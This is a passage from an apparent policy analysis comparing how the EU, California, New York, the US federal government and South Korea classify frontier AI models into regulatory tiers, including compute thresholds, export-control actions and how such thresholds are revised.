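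These advantages are reasons to let the developer decide first, but much weaker reasons to let it decide alone, because an outside check can come after the safeguards without delaying them. Even Anthropic's chief executive proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and put evaluators inside the leading companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

Of the letter's two examples, compute would be easier to verify, since chips, running time and electricity all leave records. Test results would be harder, because officials would need the model, the original set-up and enough skill to do better than the company's own testers. To verify either, officials would need access that the company could not withdraw. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between improving its models and making them safe, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic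 dropped that check midway through the project, before METR had reached a conclusion.

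## How other laws assign the decision

Laws differ on whether outsiders can overrule a developer's classification of its model. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can reject a developer's rebuttal or designate a general-purpose model itself. California and New York set a threshold by statute and leave developers to determine whether they cross it. US federal officials decide case by case, using criteria they have not published.

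### California's threshold

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers of "frontier models". According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model is designed for general output, adaptable to a wide range of tasks, and trained on a broad data set using more than 10^26 operations. That compute threshold is ten times the AI Act's. On the assumptions used earlier, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take almost eight months to reach it. Curlew, the imaginary model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, is in the EU's upper tier but isn't covered by California's law.

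As in the EU, a developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count towards the total. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that the law covers anyone who has "trained or initiated the training" of such a model, so a developer can be covered before training is finished.

Developers that meet the compute test count as large if they also pass a revenue threshold, which Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) puts at $500 million in the preceding year. Large developers must write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines that risk partly by scale, as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers that meet only the compute test have lighter duties,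 including a less detailed transparency report.

Revenue is a poor measure of a model's danger, though it is a fair measure of who can afford the required work and accountants can check it. A start-up with $40 million in sales and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations has fewer duties than an established company whose weaker model barely exceeds the compute threshold. A developer can also become "large" on 1 January without changing its model.

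In California, developers classify themselves, and no official assigns them to either group. A developer adds up its own computing operations and revenue, and starts to comply if the law covers it. The state's attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the company could then argue in court that the law did not apply to it. As in the EU, outsiders have few ways to check the developer's count.

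### No exception for harmless models

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's law lets a developer above the compute threshold avoid the classification by showing that its model is harmless. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be a frontier model in both states, even if the training run went badly and the model was weak. In the EU, the developer could file a rebuttal.

California's legislature had considered an exception before, in a draft of SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The draft would have let a developer decide for itself, before training, that its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". At that point the developer would have had only forecasts to go on. The exemption would have been easier to obtain than the EU's rebuttal, since no authority would have had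 to accept the developer's arguments first.

Leaving out the exception makes the law much simpler because nobody has to argue about benchmarks. Including a weak model adds only a modest burden, since most of the duties concern planning, publication and reporting. But no Californian official can designate a dangerous model that took less than 10^26 operations to train, so a model like Heron would stay outside the law even if it were the best in the world at finding software flaws. Lawmakers acknowledged this gap in SB 53's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may need further legislation later.

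California will review SB 53's definitions every year. The Department of Technology will begin advising lawmakers on the law's scope in 2027, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. SB 53 directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and developers can apply it before training, but it is hard for outsiders to verify. The department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays at 10^26 operations until the Legislature votes to change it.

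### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

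The amendments replaced New York's test for covered models with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original bill required both 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. As chips became cheaper, a developer could have trained an equally large model for less than $100 million and fallen outside the law. Under the final version, a developer that knows whether California's law covers its model will usually know whether New York's does too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the two laws also require identical risk frameworks and transparency reports.

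New York differs mainly in having a regulator. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reports that the office may adopt rules as needed. It could use them to settle unclear questions about counting, such as how to treat discarded synthetic data, but it probably couldn't change the 10^26 figure, which is in the statute. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office, so it will at least know which companies consider themselves covered.

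### A federal category with a classified threshold

The federal government has its own category, the "covered frontier model", and assigns models to it in a very different way. President Trump created the category on 2 June 2026 in Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities and to determine the threshold for the category. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also applies it to each model.

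The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose.

On paper, a developer that objects to the classification can decline to take part. Section 3(c) rules out reading these provisions as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. But a developer that wants to take part and thinks the NSA has misclassified its model has no formal remedy, because section 5(c) provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of gaps in coverage if major developers stayed out or the agencies set the criteria too narrowly.

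The White House finished the framework around the 1 August deadline but kept it private, so what outsiders know about it comes from leaks. In *Scoop* (Axios, 2026), published on 4 August, people briefed on White House meetings described a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework did not define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

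Most surprisingly, the framework excludes open models. It would not cover Heron, whose developer plans to publish the weights, although the EU's upper tier can include open models. The White House may have wanted to avoid burdening open developers, but a review before release is most useful when nobody can reverse the release.

Even the companies involved had trouble finding out what they had agreed to. They saw a draft and sent back changes, but they could not copy or photograph the final version when officials presented it at a meeting. On 9 September, another *Scoop* from Axios (2026) reported that the companies still had no clear definition of a covered model. One source summarised the government's position as "you know what I mean". In mid-October, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, still listed the framework's coverage as an open question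 (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Some secrecy about the benchmark is reasonable, because publishing the test questions would let developers train on them and might show attackers what to try. These risks do not explain why the definition, the deciding official's reasons or any route for objections should be secret too. The EU publishes its criteria and procedure while protecting the evidence about individual companies.

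### The order that took two models offline

The government acted without waiting for the framework. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable was generally available and had much stronger safeguards than Mythos, which only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

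Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chip-making equipment to China, and does not publish them. Commerce had never used one so broadly.

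The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company had received only verbal evidence of a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It later learned that the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

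Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight models tested could produce the exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the original report was poor evidence that Fable was unusually dangerous. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though, and the administration has a different account. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration complained that the company had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

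The Commerce Department lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed restricted. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

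Safeguards therefore mattered much more than in an EU rebuttal, where a provider cannot rely on them. The Commerce Department acted after a report of a weakness in Fable's safeguards, and Lutnick cited adequate safeguards when he relaxed the controls. A developer can fix a safeguard in two weeks, which may be why this dispute ended much faster than ByteDance's. But this approach also lets officials reopen the question whenever someone finds a new jailbreak, and Anthropic thinks perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible.

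### Challenging an export order

The letter had two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule about exports that military-intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain.

Both can be challenged. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Members of Congress had proposed a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services,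 but knows of no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to have the order annulled. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. That is probably the most promising kind of argument, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules on judicial review of agencies, which makes it much harder to bring a claim that officials merely weighed the evidence badly. Since Commerce has lifted the order, a court may decide that there is nothing left to rule on.

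Anthropic complied and negotiated. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company in its position has little reason to sue when talks might bring its product back within weeks.

### GPT-5.6 and the meaning of "voluntary"

On the day Lutnick relaxed the controls on Mythos, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, and that it limited the release at the government's request. About 20 companies got access, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The request covered all three versions of the model, including the cheapest. OpenAI objected to making this kind of process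 a long-term default but accepted it as the fastest way to a broad release.

OpenAI's own risk classification did not require the delay. The company had judged GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, to be below its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Neither OpenAI nor the government published a test that the model had failed or would have to pass. In early July, the administration approved a broad launch.

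The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that these events amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Two weeks after the government forced one company's models offline, that company's main competitor was unlikely to refuse a request. The article also warns that officials could use secret criteria to favour friends or punish critics, and notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts.

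The evidence for pressure is fairly strong, but it does not show that OpenAI would have refused a request in calmer circumstances. OpenAI was already sharing its plans with the government, and it gave its own uncertainty about the model as a reason for a phased release. "Licensing" may be too generous a term, because a licence applicant can normally read the conditions and appeal a refusal, and OpenAI could do neither.

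### Three proposals in Congress

Three major proposals from members of Congress would give the government a legal basis for blocking dangerous models, but none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. The regulator, not the developer, would make the final decision on whether a model was too dangerous.

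The proposals would leave developers with different amounts of control before that point. Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, which would give the regulator more discretion and make its decisions harder to predict. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see much of the evidence that outside reviewers now get only with a company's permission. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

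Any of these laws would still need a rule for which models the regulator examines. A compute threshold would probably leave the first step to developers, as in California. A capability test would require the regulator to examine models before it knew whether they were covered. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to add mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever officials restrict a model.

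### Asking the ministry in South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lets a company ask in advance whether its system is "high-impact" and therefore subject to extra duties. High-impact systems are those that may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights in listed areas such as healthcare, hiring and loan screening. The category classifies systems by use, as the EU AI Act's system levels do, and is unrelated to the EU's "high-impact capabilities".

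Under Article 33, a company must first review whether its system is high-impact. It may then ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer, and the ministry can consult an expert committee. For example, a bank might think software that only checks whether loan applications are complete is too minor to count as loan screening. It can ask the ministry before launch instead of finding out during an investigation.

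The procedure is most useful for companies that are really unsure which category applies. A company with a weak case for the lower category has a reason not to ask, because asking would draw the ministry's attention to its product. Article 33 leaves the details of the procedure to a presidential decree and does not itself create an appeal.

It also covers only high-impact systems. The Act has separate safety duties for AI trained with very large amounts of compute, and the decree set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the same as in California.

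### Documenting a way out of the EU's high-risk category

The AI Act itself trusts providers much more with AI systems than with general-purpose models. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education and credit scoring, and a system intended for one of them is normally high-risk. Article 6(3) makes an exception if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also meet at least one of four conditions:

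- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work a person has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk, so the exception could cover software that converts job applications into a standard format but not software that scores applicants on their likely performance.

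Under Article 6(4), the provider makes this decision itself, without needing anyone's approval. It documents its assessment before selling the system, registers the system in an EU database, and shows the documents to national authorities if they ask. If an authority has good reason to think the provider is wrong, Article 80 allows it to evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. The authority can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

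The system stays out of the high-risk category until an authority objects, so delay helps the provider, whereas in a rebuttal it hurts the provider. This arrangement is defensible because there are far more AI systems than very large models, and no authority could approve them all in advance. But a wrong classification may last for years if nobody checks it.

Registration gives authorities and the public a chance to examine a provider's decision to exempt a system. In November 2025, the Commission proposed abolishing it for exempted systems as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Providers would still have had to write the assessment, but outsiders would not have known it existed. Parliament and the Council kept registration in the compromise they reached in May 2026. They also postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses to 2 December 2027, so the exception has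 had little practical effect so far.

### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Who decides | Trigger | Burden of proof | Appeal | Review interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Provider notifies; Commission can overrule | 10^25 FLOP, or Annex XIII criteria | Provider, if above 10^25 FLOP | EU courts | On request, from six months after an Annex XIII designation |
| California, SB 53 | Developer | More than 10^26 operations; revenue over $500 million for large developers | No rebuttal possible | Defence in court if the state sues | Yearly recommendations from 2027 |
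| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developer, under the state office's rules | Same as California | No rebuttal possible | Ordinary courts | New rules as needed |
| US executive order | NSA director | Classified cyber benchmark | Not public | None under the order | Not public |
| US export-control letter | Commerce Department | Security concern about a particular model | In practice, the developer | Lawsuit on narrow grounds | At any time |
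| South Korea, high-impact AI | Company first; ministry if asked | Significant effect in a listed area | Company makes its case to the ministry | None in Article 33 | None fixed |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) and (4) | Provider; national authority can overrule | Use listed in Annex III | Provider documents the exception; authority needs a reason to reopen it | National courts | None for individual systems |

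## How tiers are revised

A model's tier can change because an authority moves the boundary between tiers or because the model crosses the existing boundary. Moving the boundary affects every model near it at once. If the European Commission raised the compute threshold tenfold, the law would stop presuming that many existing models belong in the upper tier, even though those models would be no safer than before. A single model can cross the boundary when its developer trains it further or connects it to new tools, or when a better test reveals capabilities it already had.

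### Who can move the EU's line

The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, whereas California's technology department can only recommend changes. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act (reproduced at ai-act-law.eu), the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. A delegated act lets the Commission amend technical parts of an EU law unless Parliament or the Council objects.

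Adding a benchmark could matter more than changing the compute threshold. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the compute threshold and the rule on large modifications are the only triggers for notification "in the absence of a delegated act". A delegated act could add another trigger, such as a high score on a hacking test. The developer of Heron, the imaginary model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, might then have to notify the Commission because of what the model can do.

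Article 52(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text, separately lets the Commission specify and update the Annex XIII criteria for designation. The Commission could explain how close to the leading models a model must be to qualify, or change the presumption about models with 10,000 registered business users.

Article 97 sets the procedure for both powers. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act, and sends it to Parliament and the Council at the same time. Each has three months to object and can extend the period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority. Either can block the act but not amend it, and either can revoke the Commission's power.

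This is fast by the standards of EU lawmaking but slow compared with AI development. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At fourfold growth, it doubles every six months. If the Commission set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run and the objection period lasted six months, the threshold would be a twentieth of the largest run by the time it applied.

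### No delegated act so far

By mid-2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans in September. The Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider reform of EU digital rules.

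In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have proposed or adopted a delegated act under Article 51(3) or Article 52(4). Even if it adopted one this month, the threshold would probably stay at 10^25 FLOP until March 2027, or until June if Parliament or the Council extended the objection period.

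The same internal note listed work on the criteria for systemic risk as "de-prioritised", though LexisNexis could not tell whether this ruled it out for 2026. Putting this work aside is awkward because a higher compute threshold would leave more models for the Commission to catch by designation, which depends on those criteria.

### How many models are above the line

Published counts and forecasts differ widely, partly because they cover different dates and thresholds:

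| Source | What it counts | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's list | Identified models above 10^25 FLOP, apparently up to mid-2025 | 33, plus 22 uncertain cases |
| Erben and colleagues | Forecasts above 10^25 FLOP for three dates from August 2025 to August 2026 | 25 to 2,007, from the lowest to the highest end of the ranges |
| *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | Forecast above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 |
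| Epoch AI's projection | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP | About 30 by the start of 2027, over 200 by the start of 2030 |

Epoch AI's list is the most reliable of these, but it is now a minimum. It also relies heavily on estimates. If a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average in its own checks. The estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so an error of that size could mean the true figure is 7.3 × 10^24, which is below the threshold.

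Even the low forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is about three times the number of models on the mid-2025 list. A larger tier gives officials more models to supervise. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the staff of the EU's evaluation unit at 36, roughly one person for each model on the 2025 list. If GovAI's high forecast came true and the unit did not grow, each person would have eight or nine models.

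A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have made the tier very small in 2025. Epoch AI gives numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models on its list, and of those, only Claude Opus 4 and Grok-3 are above 10^26. Both models on the list from the French company Mistral AI would have fallen below the threshold, which helps to explain why France wants a higher one. But Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have passed 10^26 FLOP within a few weeks, nearly as many as it had found above 10^25 in 2025.

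### What the commissioned studies recommend

In six studies commissioned by the Joint Research Centre (2025), outside experts propose methods the Commission could use to set the boundaries between tiers. The studies' editors stress that the recommendations are not the Commission's position.

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the current one includes older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They think compute thresholds work best for identifying the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They suggest reviewing the figure twice a year, and lean towards giving the task to a permanent body that could follow the evidence continuously. Epoch AI's projection already exceeds their target, so the threshold they recommend may need raising almost as soon as the Commission could adopt it.

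It is hard to know which way the compute threshold should move. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Limited staff is a reason to raise it, and so is society's adaptation to AI, since a model that was dangerous two years ago may be less so once defenders have similar tools. The choice depends on whether regulators want to see new abilities early or to cover every model that has reached a given level of ability.

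In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest measuring ability directly. Evaluators would run a model on several benchmarks, combine the scores into one number, and compare that number with a reference model's. They would weight the scores using principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most between models. Models that are good at one general benchmark are usually good at others, so a few combinations hold most of the information. In earlier research that the proposal builds on, three combinations explained 97 percent of the variation.

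Models that do badly on individual benchmarks would not take the rest, which would save work. The paper uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as an example of a reference model but leaves the choice to the authority. It recommends updating the benchmarks, reference model and threshold every six months, and suggests private benchmarks that developers cannot train on.

A model can have a low combined score and still excel at a dangerous skill. Suppose the reference model scores 70, 50, 75 and 90 percent on tests of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, for an equally weighted average of 71.25. If Heron scores 55, 40, 60 and 95, its average is 62.5, so it stays in the lower tier even though it beats the reference model at programming, the skill that makes it dangerous. The Commission would still need to designate such models, or have a separate test for each danger.

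Three of the other studies cover different decisions:

- *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes tests in four areas of thinking, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all.
- *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models* would compare a model's answers before and after someone modifies it. This could correct a weakness of the one-third rule for downstream modifiers, which measures how much compute they used and not what changed.
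- *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. It considers risks such as bias that become serious through wide use.

The sixth is about what safety benchmarks can reveal about systemic risk.

### Fixed, moving and capability-based lines

An example shows how the possible rules differ. Suppose the largest training run at the end of 2026 took 10^27 FLOP. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, gave roughly that figure for leading models when he criticised a proposed American threshold. Suppose also that the largest run grows fourfold each year, and that better methods cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third of the previous year's level.

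The table compares the EU's fixed threshold with two alternatives. One is always a tenth of the training compute of the largest run. The other is a capability test whose reference model took 10^26 FLOP to train in 2026, and the last row shows how much compute a new model would need to match the reference model.

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^27 | 4 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^28 |
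| Fixed threshold | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| Compute needed to match the reference model | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |

Dunlin and Siskin are hypothetical models that use the best methods of their time. One company trains Dunlin in 2026 with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and another trains Siskin in 2028 with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The fixed threshold puts both in the upper tier. Under the moving threshold, Dunlin starts in the upper tier and drops out in 2027, while Siskin never enters it. Under the capability test, both are in the upper tier permanently.

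Siskin is the better model because two years of improved methods make its 5 × 10^25 FLOP equivalent to nine times as much compute in 2026, or 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than twice Dunlin's. The moving threshold therefore excludes a stronger model than one it included two years earlier. That is acceptable if the purpose is to study whatever is new, since Siskin's abilities are familiar by 2028, but much less acceptable if the purpose is to keep a certain level of hacking ability away from criminals.

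The Act's definition supports the first purpose, because the standard for high-impact capabilities rises as models improve. To follow the definition, officials would have to keep replacing the reference model in the capability test with a stronger one, and Dunlin would eventually no longer qualify for the tier under that test either.

Erben and colleagues also warn that a moving threshold makes planning harder for developers and could tempt leading companies to disclose compute figures strategically. It could compromise confidentiality too. The Commission would probably learn the size of the largest run from a confidential notification, and publishing a threshold set at a tenth of that size would let anyone work out the original figure.

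CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation, objects to any threshold based on a single number. It sees the Act's compute thresholds for models as a significant departure from the technologically neutral definition of AI systems that the Act began with. The objection is strongest against using compute to make the final decision. Compute is still the best way to decide who has to notify, because a company knows the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test. The most workable arrangement is probably a compute threshold that the Commission raises on a published schedule, followed by a capability test once the model exists.

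### One model through many versions

When a model changes, officials first have to decide whether it is still the same model. Under paragraph 23 of the European Commission's guidelines, everything the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run belongs to one lifecycle, so it remains the same model. The Commission adopted this broad view because developers constantly merge, compress and retrain their models, which makes it hard to tell when a model has become a new one.

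If a company sells five versions over a year, all built from one pre-training run, they count as one model with one tier, whatever their names. A new pre-training run produces a new model, which may need its own notification even if the company keeps the old name.

A provider cannot leave the upper tier by renaming an upgrade. The provider also saves work by updating its existing documentation and risk assessment instead of producing new ones for each version. The Commission suggests adding more thorough risk checks at regular intervals and before important decisions.

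The rule is hardest to apply to small models distilled from larger ones. Paragraph 23 lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries of a model, and its wording could make a provider's small distilled version part of the large model's lifecycle. That would put the small version in the upper tier however weak it was. Yet the guidelines' annex lets providers leave the parent model's training out of the small model's compute count, which makes sense only if the small model is separate. A distilled model with its own large pre-training run is probably separate, but the guidelines do not settle the other cases.

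### When new evidence appears

A provider can improve a model considerably without adding much to its compute count, and letting the model browse the web and run code adds nothing to the count. Such a change can be taken into account only through designation. A European Commission FAQ confirms that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive for designation.

People sometimes learn more about a model that has stayed the same, as lawmakers expected in Recital 111 of the Act. Millions of users will try things that its testers did not think of.

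METR's template for a safety framework shows how a developer might decide when to look again. The developer runs quick tests during development

- each time effective compute doubles;
- after each phase of later training;
- before giving more teams access to the model;
- before connecting it to new tools;
- before using it for significant internal operations;
- when it shows new abilities on benchmarks.

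Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If methods stayed the same, raising training compute from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would double effective compute more than three times.

METR's template requires the full assessment, which takes longer, before release and whenever the model, its uses or the assumptions behind the risk decision change materially. The developer also repeats it every six months for its most capable models. The developer can skip this repeat if nothing relevant has changed since its last report, if it will release a stronger model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one it has already assessed.

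New evidence can move a model up more easily than down. If a test shows that a lower-tier model can write working exploits, the Commission can designate it. If a test shows that an upper-tier model is weaker than expected, whether it moves down depends on how it entered the tier.

### No clear way out for an overtaken model

Article 52(5) offers reassessment only for models designated under Annex XIII. A provider that notified the Commission and accepted the upper tier has no right to reassessment, even after newer models have become far more capable than its own.

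Llama 3.1-405B is a good example of an affected model. Meta released its weights in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. If leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP, they use about 26 times as much. Meta has until August 2027, three years after the release, to comply with the Act for this model.

A provider in this position could argue that its model has left the tier automatically. Article 51(1)(a) covers a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, and under paragraph 38 of the guidelines, the required level is expected to change over time. On this argument, a model that no longer matches the most advanced ones no longer has those capabilities, so it no longer meets the legal condition.

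Cumulative compute can never fall, so the law will always presume that a model that has passed 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities. The provider would have to rebut this presumption, but Article 52(2) lets it present its arguments only with its notification, which it made years ago, when the model may well have been among the best in the world.

A provider could stop applying the upper-tier duties and wait for the Commission to object, but it would risk a fine. It could informally ask the AI Office to take the model off the list of upper-tier models, since Article 52(6) requires the Commission to keep that list up to date. It could also withdraw the model from the market, which would end the dispute without settling whether the model belonged in the upper tier.

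A delegated act that raised the threshold above the model's compute would remove the presumption, and the Commission would then need actual evidence of high-impact capabilities to keep the model in the tier. But the act would also remove the presumption for every other model below the new threshold, including any that are still dangerous. Only new legislation could extend the right to reassessment, because the Commission's delegated powers do not cover Article 52(5). In the meantime, the Commission could revise its guidelines and agree to consider late arguments from providers whose models have fallen behind the most advanced ones.

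The gap may matter less than it first appears. Companies retire most old models anyway, and a provider that has not changed its model may have little new to assess. The gap matters most for open-weight developers, who cannot retire the copies that people have downloaded and who lose the documentation exemptions for as long as the model stays in the tier. There is also an argument for keeping old models in the tier, since, as Hacker and colleagues point out, a model does not become less risky because someone else has released a better one. But lawmakers probably did not want tiers to be permanent for that reason, because they gave designated models a way out.

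### How companies move their own lines

A company can rewrite its safety framework at any time, and the effect is not always obvious, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

In October 2024, a model met Anthropic's AI research threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically accelerate AI progress. In March 2025, Anthropic split these criteria into two thresholds with separate safeguards. The current policy no longer contains the entry-level threshold. Its criteria are now whether a model could replace the whole research staff, or whether the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

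The change raised the threshold for automation. A model that could do everything a junior researcher does, but could not replace a senior one, would have crossed the 2025 threshold but would not meet the current test for replacing staff. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was becoming harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached its AI research threshold, and the rewritten policy that followed dropped the entry-level test.

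The acceleration part of the threshold probably became easier to meet. Both the 2025 policy and the current one require two years' progress in one, but the 2025 policy measured this against the average from 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic estimated at a 35-fold gain in effective compute each year. A model therefore had to contribute to a gain of 35 × 35, or more than 1,000-fold, in a single year. In the current policy's example, a normal year brings only a 9-fold gain, so two years' progress in one is an 81-fold gain. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met this part of the threshold.

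Applying the old and new rules to the same hypothetical model is more reliable than searching each version for the word "threshold", which would miss both changes. METR's template helps by including a changelog and a review of the framework at least once a year.

A company can also relax its requirements without changing the threshold. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which may let a developer go ahead with a riskier model because competitors have already released unsafe ones. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed these clauses with companies that have signed the EU's code of practice. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the office emphasised that developers should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. This limit is sensible because otherwise the least careful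 company would set the standard for everyone else.

### Forecasting the next tier

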